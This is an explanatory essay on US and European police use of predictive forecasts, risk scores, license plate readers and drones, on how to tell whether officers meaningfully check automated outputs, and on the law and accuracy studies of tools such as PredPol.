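# Automated suspicion and force in policing: how to judge who is deciding

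## What the systems do and where a person is supposed to decide

Police departments in the United States use software to forecast where crime will happen, rank people by risk and read the license plates of passing cars. They also send robots and drones to look at scenes before officers arrive. Agencies have had some of these tools for decades, but their speed and scope have grown, as Watford reported in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026). State legislatures and departments are still writing the rules.

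Departments generally describe the tools as decision support, meaning that the software or machine gives information and a person decides what to do. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh gave the usual description of predictive tools, as aids to human judgment and not replacements for it.

Whether that description holds for a given tool depends on a sequence of steps that is much the same for all of them. Software or a machine takes in data, such as crime reports or a photograph of a car, and produces an output, which might be a map, a score, an alert or a live picture. A person then has a chance to check the output, after which police either act on it or do not. There may also be a record from which somebody else could later work out what the person checking the output actually did.

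Nobody has an exact count of the departments involved. The widest tally is the *Atlas of Surveillance*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compiles with students and volunteers from news reports and public records. By August 2026 it held more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions, which its compilers say is only a small part of the total. According to the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026), 83 percent of the agencies represented at an April 2026 roundtable had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but agencies that attend such a meeting are probably keener on AI than the rest.

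### Forecasts of places

A place-based forecast predicts where crime is likely in a given period, and commanders use it to direct patrols. The idea took hold around 2009, and the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) includes law professor Andrew Ferguson's account of how the early tools worked. One tool borrowed from earthquake research, because some property crimes raise the chance of similar crimes nearby soon afterward, much as a quake brings aftershocks. It used the type, time and place of past incidents and calls for service, but not arrests, to map 500-by-500-foot squares with a raised risk of a particular crime. Another tool added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and colored whole zones by risk. A rival approach looked at the physical surroundings, on the theory, for example, that a gas station open late at night draws people who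 then get into fights.

Whoever assigns the patrols should decide first, and then the officer in the car. The vendor advised patrolling the square or parking a police car in it. A sensible check would cover whether the underlying reports reflect crime or just who calls the police, and whether a patrol car would help with the problem. The records may not show whether anyone made that check. Ferguson noted that the earthquake-style tool could log how long officers spent in each square, which would show that they followed the map but not whether anyone questioned it.

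A forecast of this kind names no one, so the burden falls on whoever lives in or passes through the square. They see more police, and critics feared from the start that officers would treat a predicted high-crime area as a reason to stop more people. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, answered at the same workshop that police have always made forecasts. A sergeant used to send extra officers to the areas he thought were bad, and he had his own biases and no data that anyone could inspect. Ratcliffe seems right about the earlier practice, but that doesn't settle whether anyone checks the newer forecast.

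Departments ended or redesigned many of the early programs, and prediction has since become part of larger products. In South Fulton, Georgia, police work with IBM on a platform that pools data and helps predict crime patterns, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* describes how many agencies combine forecasts, plate reads, gunshot detectors and drone video in a real-time crime center. This makes it hard to count how many agencies use forecasting, and the clearest recent figures cover only Michigan. In a 2025 University of Michigan survey reported by WCMU (2025), 3 percent of the state's sheriffs and police chiefs said their agencies used AI or other predictive tools. When the university's CLOSUP center earlier asked local governments a similar question, 2 percent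 said their police already used such tools, and 51 percent did not know whether their police used them or soon would (*Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*).

### Scores for people

A person-based score is a ranking or label that says how likely a named person is to commit or suffer crime. The arithmetic can be very simple, as it was in Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police program. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the department, describes the program's formula in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A person got five points each for a violent crime on their record, documented gang affiliation, a past arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This put too many people on the list for it to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact, which made five contacts count as much as a violent crime.

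The system produced a ranked list of people and a detailed bulletin on each person near the top, which officers could read at the station or on their laptops. Their instructions were to find, stop and interview these people. The officer on the street was the human check, with wide discretion over how each encounter went. But each time an officer stopped someone on the list, that person's score rose by a point, which made another stop more likely.

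The harm to the person named is repeated police attention, possibly without a new offense to prompt it. In Chicago, a police officer, sometimes with a social worker, visited the people ranked highest on a similar list. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies went out to find and question people from a list of about 1,000.

Some departments use a different product, the threat score, which an officer sees just before meeting someone. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police warned at the workshop that a high score may lead an officer to take extra precautions, but may also lead him to use force he would not otherwise have used.

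Scores of this kind are much rarer than forecasts about places. Mourtgos pointed out that the famous programs come from large, well-funded departments, while nearly 70 percent of US departments employ fewer than 25 officers. John Hollywood of the research organization RAND said another reason is that the predictions are often too weak and general to guide any action.

### License plate readers

A license plate reader is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles, turns each plate into text and stores the time and place. Police mount the cameras on poles and patrol cars. *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, explains the mechanics, which have not changed much. Police use the data in three different ways, and who should decide depends on the use.

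The best-known use of automated license plate readers is the alert. Software compares each plate the cameras read with a hot list of plates wanted by police, such as those of stolen cars, and messages officers in the area when one matches. Before making a stop, the officer who receives the alert should confirm that the car really carries the listed plate and that the listing is still current, because the camera can misread a plate and the list can be out of date. If police stop a car on a false alert, the driver may face drawn guns, as a woman in San Francisco did after a misread. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) catalogs more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops and officers who stalked romantic interests. The institute is a law firm that opposes the way police use the cameras. Its list is evidence that these incidents happen, but it doesn't measure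 how often.

A stored-records search returns where a vehicle has been seen. An officer can plot one car's sightings or pull up every car that passed one spot. Newer systems can search without a plate number, and The Next Web (2026) gives the sample query "green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker". The officer running the search decides whether there is a good enough reason for it, and it can happen without any encounter on the street. The driver loses privacy and will probably never learn of it unless a criminal case follows.

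Pattern analysis is software that flags a vehicle or person because their behavior resembles a profile, even though no crime has been reported. It can draw on plate records, which software can use to predict a car's routes, and on other travel data. The trade outlet FedScoop found in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory of AI uses that the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, runs machine learning on airline travel data. An analyst or officer should decide whether the resemblance means anything. This is harder than confirming a plate alert, which can be checked against the plate itself, because there may be nothing to check a profile match against. An innocent traveler can be stopped and questioned for taking an unusual route.

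Plate readers are by far the most widespread of these tools. The largest maker, Flock Safety, has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies according to Michigan Public (2026), while ASIS International, a security industry association, puts its customers at 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 agencies. That would be roughly 30 to 40 percent of agencies. Makers don't publish camera totals, so volunteers map the cameras. One such map, which is likely incomplete, showed 133,607 readers in August 2026, about 82 percent of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US*. Some cities have canceled their Flock contracts after public protest, but Axon, a competitor, says more agencies are buying its readers.

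### Robots and drones

A remotely operated robot is a ground machine or drone that a person controls from a distance. Unlike the software above, its main output is a picture, and it can also act physically.

Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s. An operator steers the robot by video feed, and a commander decides its task. The best-known current model is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the US and Canada use it, according to a company count reported in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). A Pennsylvania bomb squad wanted Spot to inspect explosives and find barricaded suspects inside buildings, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot joins Montgomery County PA Sheriffs Bomb Squad*.

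Sending in a machine to look around first can help the person in the building, since it may spare everyone a confrontation, but it also puts a camera in a home. Such a machine can carry a weapon too, as in Dallas in 2016, when police killed a gunman with explosives on a robot.

Drones have moved further toward automation. In a drone-as-first-responder program, a drone flies from a launchpad, often on a rooftop, to the address of an emergency call and usually arrives before the officers do. It sends live video to a remote pilot and to the responding officers, who decide how to approach. Police can store, share and analyze the footage like any other video. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) describes how software increasingly handles the flight, so that one operator can run several drones at once. That operator still decides,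 at least on paper, where each drone goes and what it films, but has less attention for each.

Police drones mainly threaten privacy. They can film backyards, roofs and the inside of rooms through windows, from far enough away that nobody notices. An analysis of Chula Vista, California, found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music, although police and vendors justify the programs by citing armed suspects and car wrecks.

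Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which simplified its process in April 2025. EFF found that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained one under the new process by February 2026, and FAA's *Drone Debrief* similarly reports more than 950 waivers in eight months. A waiver permits these flights but doesn't show that an agency makes them. CJTTEC, a consortium that evaluates criminal justice technology, estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones in some way but only several dozen had a first-responder program, though the exact number is unknown.

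### The legal rules behind a stop, a search and the use of force

Several US rules come up whenever someone challenges how police used one of these tools. Most are based on the Fourth Amendment, which bars "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause (quoted in Bomboy 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

Legally, police conduct a search when they intrude on something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they then generally need a warrant. Reading one plate on a public road isn't a search, and courts have regularly let officers check a plate against a database without any suspicion. But in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's phone location data from Google.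 *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (UNC School of Government, 2026) explains the ruling, which concerned phones, not cars. Courts disagree about warrantless searches of stored plate records. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled against such a search in October 2026 and that a federal judge in Alabama allowed one the next month.

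Police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts rather than a hunch, to stop someone briefly. They need probable cause, a stronger factual basis, for an arrest or a warrant. One database record can be enough for reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an officer may stop a car after learning that its registered owner has a revoked license, unless something suggests that someone else is driving. The officer in that case ran the plate by hand and matched the truck in front of him to the record.

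If police break these rules, the usual remedy in a criminal case is suppression, meaning the court excludes evidence that police obtained unlawfully. Suppression can also cover any further evidence that the first piece led them to. There is a large exception for officers who relied in good faith on a warrant that later turns out to be defective. In those cases, courts generally admit the evidence, which is why Chatrie will probably gain nothing from winning. Suppression also doesn't help a driver whom officers stop by mistake and release, because there is no trial and no evidence to exclude, so the driver would have to sue.

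Force has its own standard, which the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* in 1989. Force must be "objectively reasonable", judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and without hindsight. Judges and juries consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person resisted or tried to flee. The viewpoint of an officer on the scene is hard to apply when the officer is operating a device from a distance.

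These tests are mostly objective. A judge looks at the facts available to the officer and ordinarily does not ask how, or even whether, the officer weighed them. An officer who studied an alert for a minute and one who simply obeyed it can therefore look identical in court and in the department's files. Automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, is a reason to expect some officers to simply obey. When an outcome follows from a tool's output because the person in charge adds no effective check, it is a de facto decision, whatever the department's policy calls it. The practical test is whether that person could have stopped the outcome and sometimes does stop such outcomes. For each of these tools, the question is when decision support has become a de facto decision, and what signs would let an outsider tell.

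## How to tell whether a tool advises or decides

A department that calls its software decision support may be right, but the label is weak evidence that a person is deciding. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported the hiring manager, but the regulator concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that it was often making the decision. In one case study, the software marked applicants red, amber or green. The manager had learned to review every score, but concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager had submitted them.

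Police officers often have less time than a hiring manager, so nobody should assume they do better. An auditor, a defense lawyer or a police lieutenant who reviews a tool can ask four questions about the person who is supposed to check its output:

1. Does the person see the reasons for the output?
2. Do they hold information that did not come from the tool?
3. Do they have the time and the authority to refuse?
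4. Do they ever refuse?

### What the four questions look for

An officer can't judge an output without knowing what produced it. A plate alert is based on the photograph, the characters the software read and the entry on the hot list. The reviewer should find out whether the officer's screen shows all three or only the word "stolen". Scores are harder to explain, but the formula in Operation LASER was short enough to cover at a shift briefing, so an officer could have worked out that a man ranked high mostly because police kept stopping him. If a vendor keeps its formula secret, nobody in the department can work out why someone ranked high.

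Seeing the reasons doesn't help much if they all come from the same machine. An officer who reads the plate on the car and asks a dispatcher whether the listing is still current has two facts the camera did not supply. A second officer who looks at the same blurry photograph adds no such fact. Ben Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. Pattern analysis is the worst case, because officers may get the first independent fact only after the stop, too late to justify it.

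Whether people have the time and authority to reject an alert depends partly on written policy and partly on what happens to those who do. An officer who ignores a correct alert will probably have to explain it to a sergeant, while one who acts on a false alert can say the system flagged it. Anyone assessing a tool should therefore ask whether officers have got into trouble for declining its alerts. In a 2019 post, summarized in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised organizations not to penalize reviewers for overriding a system. People can also run out of time because they have too much to watch, as when one operator runs several drones.

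A department can have all of this on paper without it making any difference, so the reviewer also needs to know whether officers ever decline an alert. Asking the staff isn't enough. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent said they do significant checking, but neither figure shows how many mistakes the checks catch. Logs are better evidence, provided they include the alerts that officers declined. If officers declined none of a thousand alerts, either the tool was never wrong or nobody was really checking.

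If officers have no independent information or no power to refuse, the tool is deciding, because they can't act as a check on it. Good answers on reasons, information and authority show only that a check is possible. Even frequent refusals prove little until someone has looked at which alerts the officers refused.

### Counting the mistakes that people stop

The most useful number is the share of false alerts that a human check stops before police act on them. It equals the number of false alerts officers declined divided by the total number of false alerts they received.

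An invented department, A, receives 200 plate alerts in a year, of which 60 are false. Officers act on 54 of these and decline 6, so they catch 10 percent of the false alerts. They also act on all 140 correct alerts, which means they follow the software 194 times out of 200, an agreement rate of 97 percent.

That 97 percent can't support a police chief's claim that the software is reliable or a critic's claim that the officers are rubber stamps. Department B also gets 200 alerts, but only 6 are false, and its officers spot all 6, so its agreement rate is 97 percent too. Department C has the same software as A, but its officers ignore one alert in ten, roughly at random, because they are busy or don't like the system.

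| | Department A | Department B | Department C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| False alerts | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| False alerts declined | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Good alerts declined | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Share of false alerts caught | 10% | 100% | 10% |

C's officers catch no more mistakes than A's and also let 14 wanted cars go, even though C's agreement rate alone makes it look more independent. So a reviewer should ask for both the share of false alerts caught and the share of good alerts declined, since a department could reach 100 percent on the first measure by ignoring the system.

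B's perfect record covers only six cases, so it could be partly luck. A check that catches 60 percent of false alerts in the long run would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

It is hard to find out which alerts were false. When officers stop a car on a bad alert, they usually learn of the mistake at the roadside. When they decline an alert, the department won't know whether they were right unless someone later compares the photograph with the listing. A department can also plant known errors in a training exercise and count how many officers notice, although officers who suspect a test will look harder than they do on a night shift.

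Other tools' outputs can't be checked against known answers in this way. If officers stop a driver because of an unusual route and find nothing, that driver may still have been smuggling something last week, and nobody can prove otherwise. A forecast that a burglary is likely in some square isn't false just because no burglary happened. For those tools, the reviewer has to rely more on the questions about reasons, independent information and authority, and on reading individual refusals.

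### What people do with a machine's output

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka and colleagues, whose 1999 work Green cites, ran a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring, and people with it made both kinds of error. The share of false alerts caught measures only errors of commission, so it misses cases where a patrol officer stops noticing things because the screen shows no alerts.

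The most relevant police evidence in Green's review comes from London trials of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Officers could reject any match. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who evaluated the trials, found that officers judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Officers can trust a system far too much and still stop some of its errors. Suppose two matches in every ten were right. Officers would then have believed six in ten, so they would have accepted at least four of the eight wrong matches and caught at most half of the errors. That is poor for a system whose mistakes lead police to stop people in the street, but much better than the 10 percent caught in the invented department.

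Green mainly studies the policies that rely on such checks. He collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and the manuals for some controversial American risk scores, and sorted them by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for human input to be "meaningful". He objects that almost any token human involvement gets around the restrictions in the first group. Discretion fails because people are bad at telling when the algorithm is wrong. None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely.

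There is evidence that rejecting a tool's advice can also do harm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often depart from the advice of pretrial risk scores, frequently to jail people whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A reviewer who measured independence by counting how often judges rejected the advice would rate these judges highly.

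Green concludes that human oversight policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person at the screen. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the tool. The demand for evidence seems right, and one obvious measure is the share of false alerts caught. His broader claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is harder to apply to all police tools. Matching a stranger's face to a photograph is hard even for someone who is trying, but comparing seven characters on a license plate is easy for anyone who looks. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

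Fieldwork on policing has also found many people who don't defer to software. Brayne and Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, studied a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Professionals in both places resented predictive algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some dragged their feet, and others obscured the data that the systems relied on. Sarah Brayne, who interviewed, observed and rode along with the Los Angeles police from 2013 to 2018, also described officers there resisting surveillance by their managers, according to Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, found officers who ignored or resisted predictions.

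Fussey worked on both the London evaluation and this later study, so the difference can't just come from some researchers expecting officers to follow the tools and others expecting them to resist. It more likely comes from the decisions officers face when using each tool. A forecast suggests where to patrol in a quiet hour, and an officer loses nothing by ignoring it. A match names a person who is already walking away, so the officer has only a few seconds to decide what to do. If that is right, findings about one tool are of little use in judging another, and a department has to measure each of its tools separately.

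An officer who resists every prediction isn't checking them. He behaves like the officers in department C and wastes the good predictions along with the bad. Brayne and Christin argue that the technology moves discretion to places that are harder to see. A reviewer who finds that patrol officers have little say should therefore look at who enters the data, who decides which alerts reach them and who sets the score that triggers a visit.

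It is difficult to tell from an office whether a tool advises or decides. For *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher put researchers in patrol cars during a randomized experiment in a large US city to learn how forecasts fit with ordinary patrol work. Officers in both marked and unmarked cars had orders to patrol the predicted squares. A passenger can hear an officer's reason for driving to a square, which a location log doesn't record.

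### How the law draws the line

American courts have mostly asked whether the person using the tool was free to disagree with it. Green describes two cases where the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin let judges use risk scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. This test establishes whether officials have the authority to disagree, but not whether they use it, and European law has gone further.

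The leading European case is about credit. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this decision-support argument.

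The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision.

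The judges also worried that the applicant could be left without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe her one, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. A police department that buys a secret formula from a vendor may be in much the same position as the bank.

As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. In effect the court relied on something close to an agreement rate, which can't be used to tell department A from department B. But the court only needed to know whether the score determines what happens to the applicant. If it does, she should have rights against whoever produced it, whether the bank's staff are careless or the score is excellent. Someone who wants to know whether wrong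 alerts lead to wrongful stops also needs the error counts. The ICO's 2019 post falls between these approaches, since it treated a decision as possibly automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, governs police work on crime. Its Article 11, which appears in *Chapter II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Member states may make exceptions by law, but only with safeguards, including at least the right to have a person at the agency intervene. The GDPR also uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so a lawyer could argue, by analogy with the SCHUFA case, that an alert which nearly always leads to a stop is itself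 the decision. Courts may not accept the whole analogy, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a police force usually runs the software and makes the stop itself. A place-based forecast probably falls outside Article 11 because it concerns a square on a map, not a particular person.

Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added new sections for police to the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They came fully into force on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a force can no longer avoid the rules with a token click. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. Ministers can issue regulations defining what counts as meaningful,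 which could make the test stricter or leave it with no effect.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account of the phrase so far. Its criteria are close to the four questions. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before the organization applies it. Every decision must get this review, so occasional spot checks don't qualify, and the organization should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

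The draft covers general data protection law. The ICO is also revising its separate guide for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The current version already rules out a "token review" and requires someone with the competence and authority to change the decision. It also describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That may be true, but most of the employers in the hiring study thought the same about their own decisions.

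The 2025 Act also lets police make significant automated decisions in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. They must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. A force can skip these safeguards where they would prejudice the detection of crime, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. Reconsidering a decision afterwards works when police can undo it, such as putting a name on a list, but it doesn't help a driver whom officers have already ordered out of the car at gunpoint.

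Record-keeping has also worsened. Police no longer have to log why staff looked up or disclosed personal information in an automated system, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Without those entries, it is harder for an outsider to reconstruct what an officer was thinking. However, Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from a government minister in the House of Lords, notes that every chief constable has signed a covenant against accepting AI outputs uncritically. The government is also setting up a public register of police AI tools, with an accountable officer for each one. But the covenant is only a promise, and neither measure requires a force to publish how many errors its officers catch.

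The EU's AI Act bans some crime prediction outright and requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight rules. Makers must supply the systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These rules cover reasons and the power to refuse fairly well, but they set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

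Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check might have helped in London if the second person had looked afresh. But EU or national law can lift the requirement for police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

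## Checking forecasts of where crime will happen

Reviewers can't score place-based forecasts one at a time, as they can plate alerts, but they can score a year's worth together. They can count the crimes that fell inside the flagged squares and see whether a plain map of past crimes would have predicted as many. They can also check whether crime fell when officers followed the forecasts, and whom the officers stopped. The best-studied tool is PredPol, software modeled on earthquake forecasting that grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. Its maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021.

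### How PredPol made its map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) set out the formula in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The software lays a grid over the city, with boxes 150 meters (about 500 feet) on a side, and calculates an expected rate of crime for each box:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate in box n at time t, for instance in crimes per day.
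- μₙ is the background rate of the box, which is high if police recorded many crimes there over the past year.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the box, and the sum Σᵢ runs over all of them.
- θ is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off, on average.
- ω is the speed at which this effect fades.

Suppose a hypothetical box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or three to four a year, with θ set to 0.2 and ω to 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the rate rises by θω, or 0.02, to 0.03. It falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to the background rate after a month.

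The software sets these values itself. It starts with a guess, estimates how likely each recorded crime was to be an aftershock of an earlier one, recalculates the values from those estimates, and repeats this until they settle. In the trials it did so at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of records. It then ranked the boxes and put the top 20 in each police division on a map, usually for a 12-hour shift. At roll call, officers got a printout showing the boxes and the nearest cross streets, but not why any box was chosen.

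A box could rank high only because police had recorded a lot of crime there in the past year or some crime there recently, so the reasons would have been short. Usually the reason was the past year's crime. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the software's boxes were the same the next day and 62 percent remained a month later. The human analysts who drew the competing maps kept only 27 percent of their boxes from one day to the next.

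### Comparing hit rates

The usual hit rate is the share of all crimes that fall inside the flagged boxes. It means little on its own, because flagging the whole city would give a perfect hit rate. Patrols also distort it, since a good forecast counts as a miss if officers visit the box and scare off a burglar.

Mohler and colleagues therefore scored forecasts that officers had not seen. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, the software and a crime analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift on 58 days in early 2013, and no officer got either map. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which map officers took on patrol, and the researchers scored the other one. Afterward they worked out how many crimes a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes would have predicted.

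| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software did best everywhere, and the analysts' forecasts were not statistically better than the seven-day map, although the analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on them. But the map used only seven days of data, while the software used a full year. If θ is zero, the formula produces a map of the past year's crimes, which any department can draw for itself. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which the full formula beat long-term maps, but they didn't include such a map in this comparison. Since most of the boxes stayed in place for weeks, much of the software's advantage may have come from using more data. Running a one-year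 map alongside the software would help a department see what it is paying for.

Another measure is the prediction accuracy index, which divides the share of crimes that fell in the flagged area by the share of the total area flagged. The software scored 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles. Maidstone's score is higher partly because the division covers 393 square kilometers and Southwest covers 34, so 20 boxes are a far smaller fraction of Maidstone. The index is therefore useful for comparing two methods in the same district, but not for comparing two cities.

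*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) checks PredPol's forecasts for an ordinary customer, Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000. The reporters had found predictions for dozens of cities on an unsecured server, and Plainfield gave them crime reports and patrol records. Officers had been in the predicted box at the right time for only 129 of 23,760 predictions, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. Plainfield was therefore close to a silent test, since the forecasts had little or no effect on patrols. The reporters dropped the 129 and matched the other 23,631 to reported crimes by type, shift and place, widening the boxes to 600 feet to allow for near misses.

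Fewer than 100 predictions matched. For robbery and aggravated assault the success rate was 0.6 percent, and for burglary it was 0.1 percent.

These percentages are the share of predictions that came true, not the share of crimes the software predicted. There were 5,722 predictions of robbery or assault and only 139 such crimes, so if each crime could match only one prediction, a perfect forecast would have scored 2.4 percent. The software predicted 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent. That is about the Maidstone figure, but in a small city where the boxes cover much more of the map. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it didn't calculate what random boxes or a hot-spot map would have scored, so nobody can say whether the software beat them, or by how much.

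A single Plainfield prediction was of little use to an officer. The software issued about 80 a day, while the most crimes of any kind the city recorded in one day was 22. An officer who drove to every predicted robbery would have been in the wrong place more than 99 times in 100. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that the department paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, and that a police captain doubted anyone had used the software much, "if at all". Yet the company's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas.

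Philadelphia tried HunchLab, which combined past crime with features such as bus stops and schools and with figures on income and rent. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that in districts where police didn't use the forecasts, the target areas held 14 percent of property crimes on about 7 percent of the land, twice what chance would give. The researchers had made the software less accurate by requiring three target areas in every district, and on about 40 percent of shifts there was no property crime to predict. They also accepted a little random shuffling of the target areas, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring. Nobody can now tell which inputs mattered for which crime, because the log files were no longer available after HunchLab's maker sold it.

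### Whether crime fell

An accurate map is useful only if officers can act on it. Mohler and colleagues tested whether patrols using such maps reduced crime in three Los Angeles divisions on 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a random draw decided whether officers got boxes chosen by the software or by an analyst. The two maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to use spare time to "get in the box". On days with the software's map, each 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a drop of 7.4 percent. With the analysts' maps, the estimated drop was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

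The 7.4 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing software days with a lot of patrol to software days with little, and nobody assigned the patrol time at random. Officers went to the boxes when calls for service left them free, and days with few calls probably also have few crimes.

The trial also did not show that the software's map prevented more crime than the analysts' map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to show this. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating programs, nevertheless presents the 7.4 percent as a significant difference between the two maps. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and three more of the 2015 authors sat on its advisory board.

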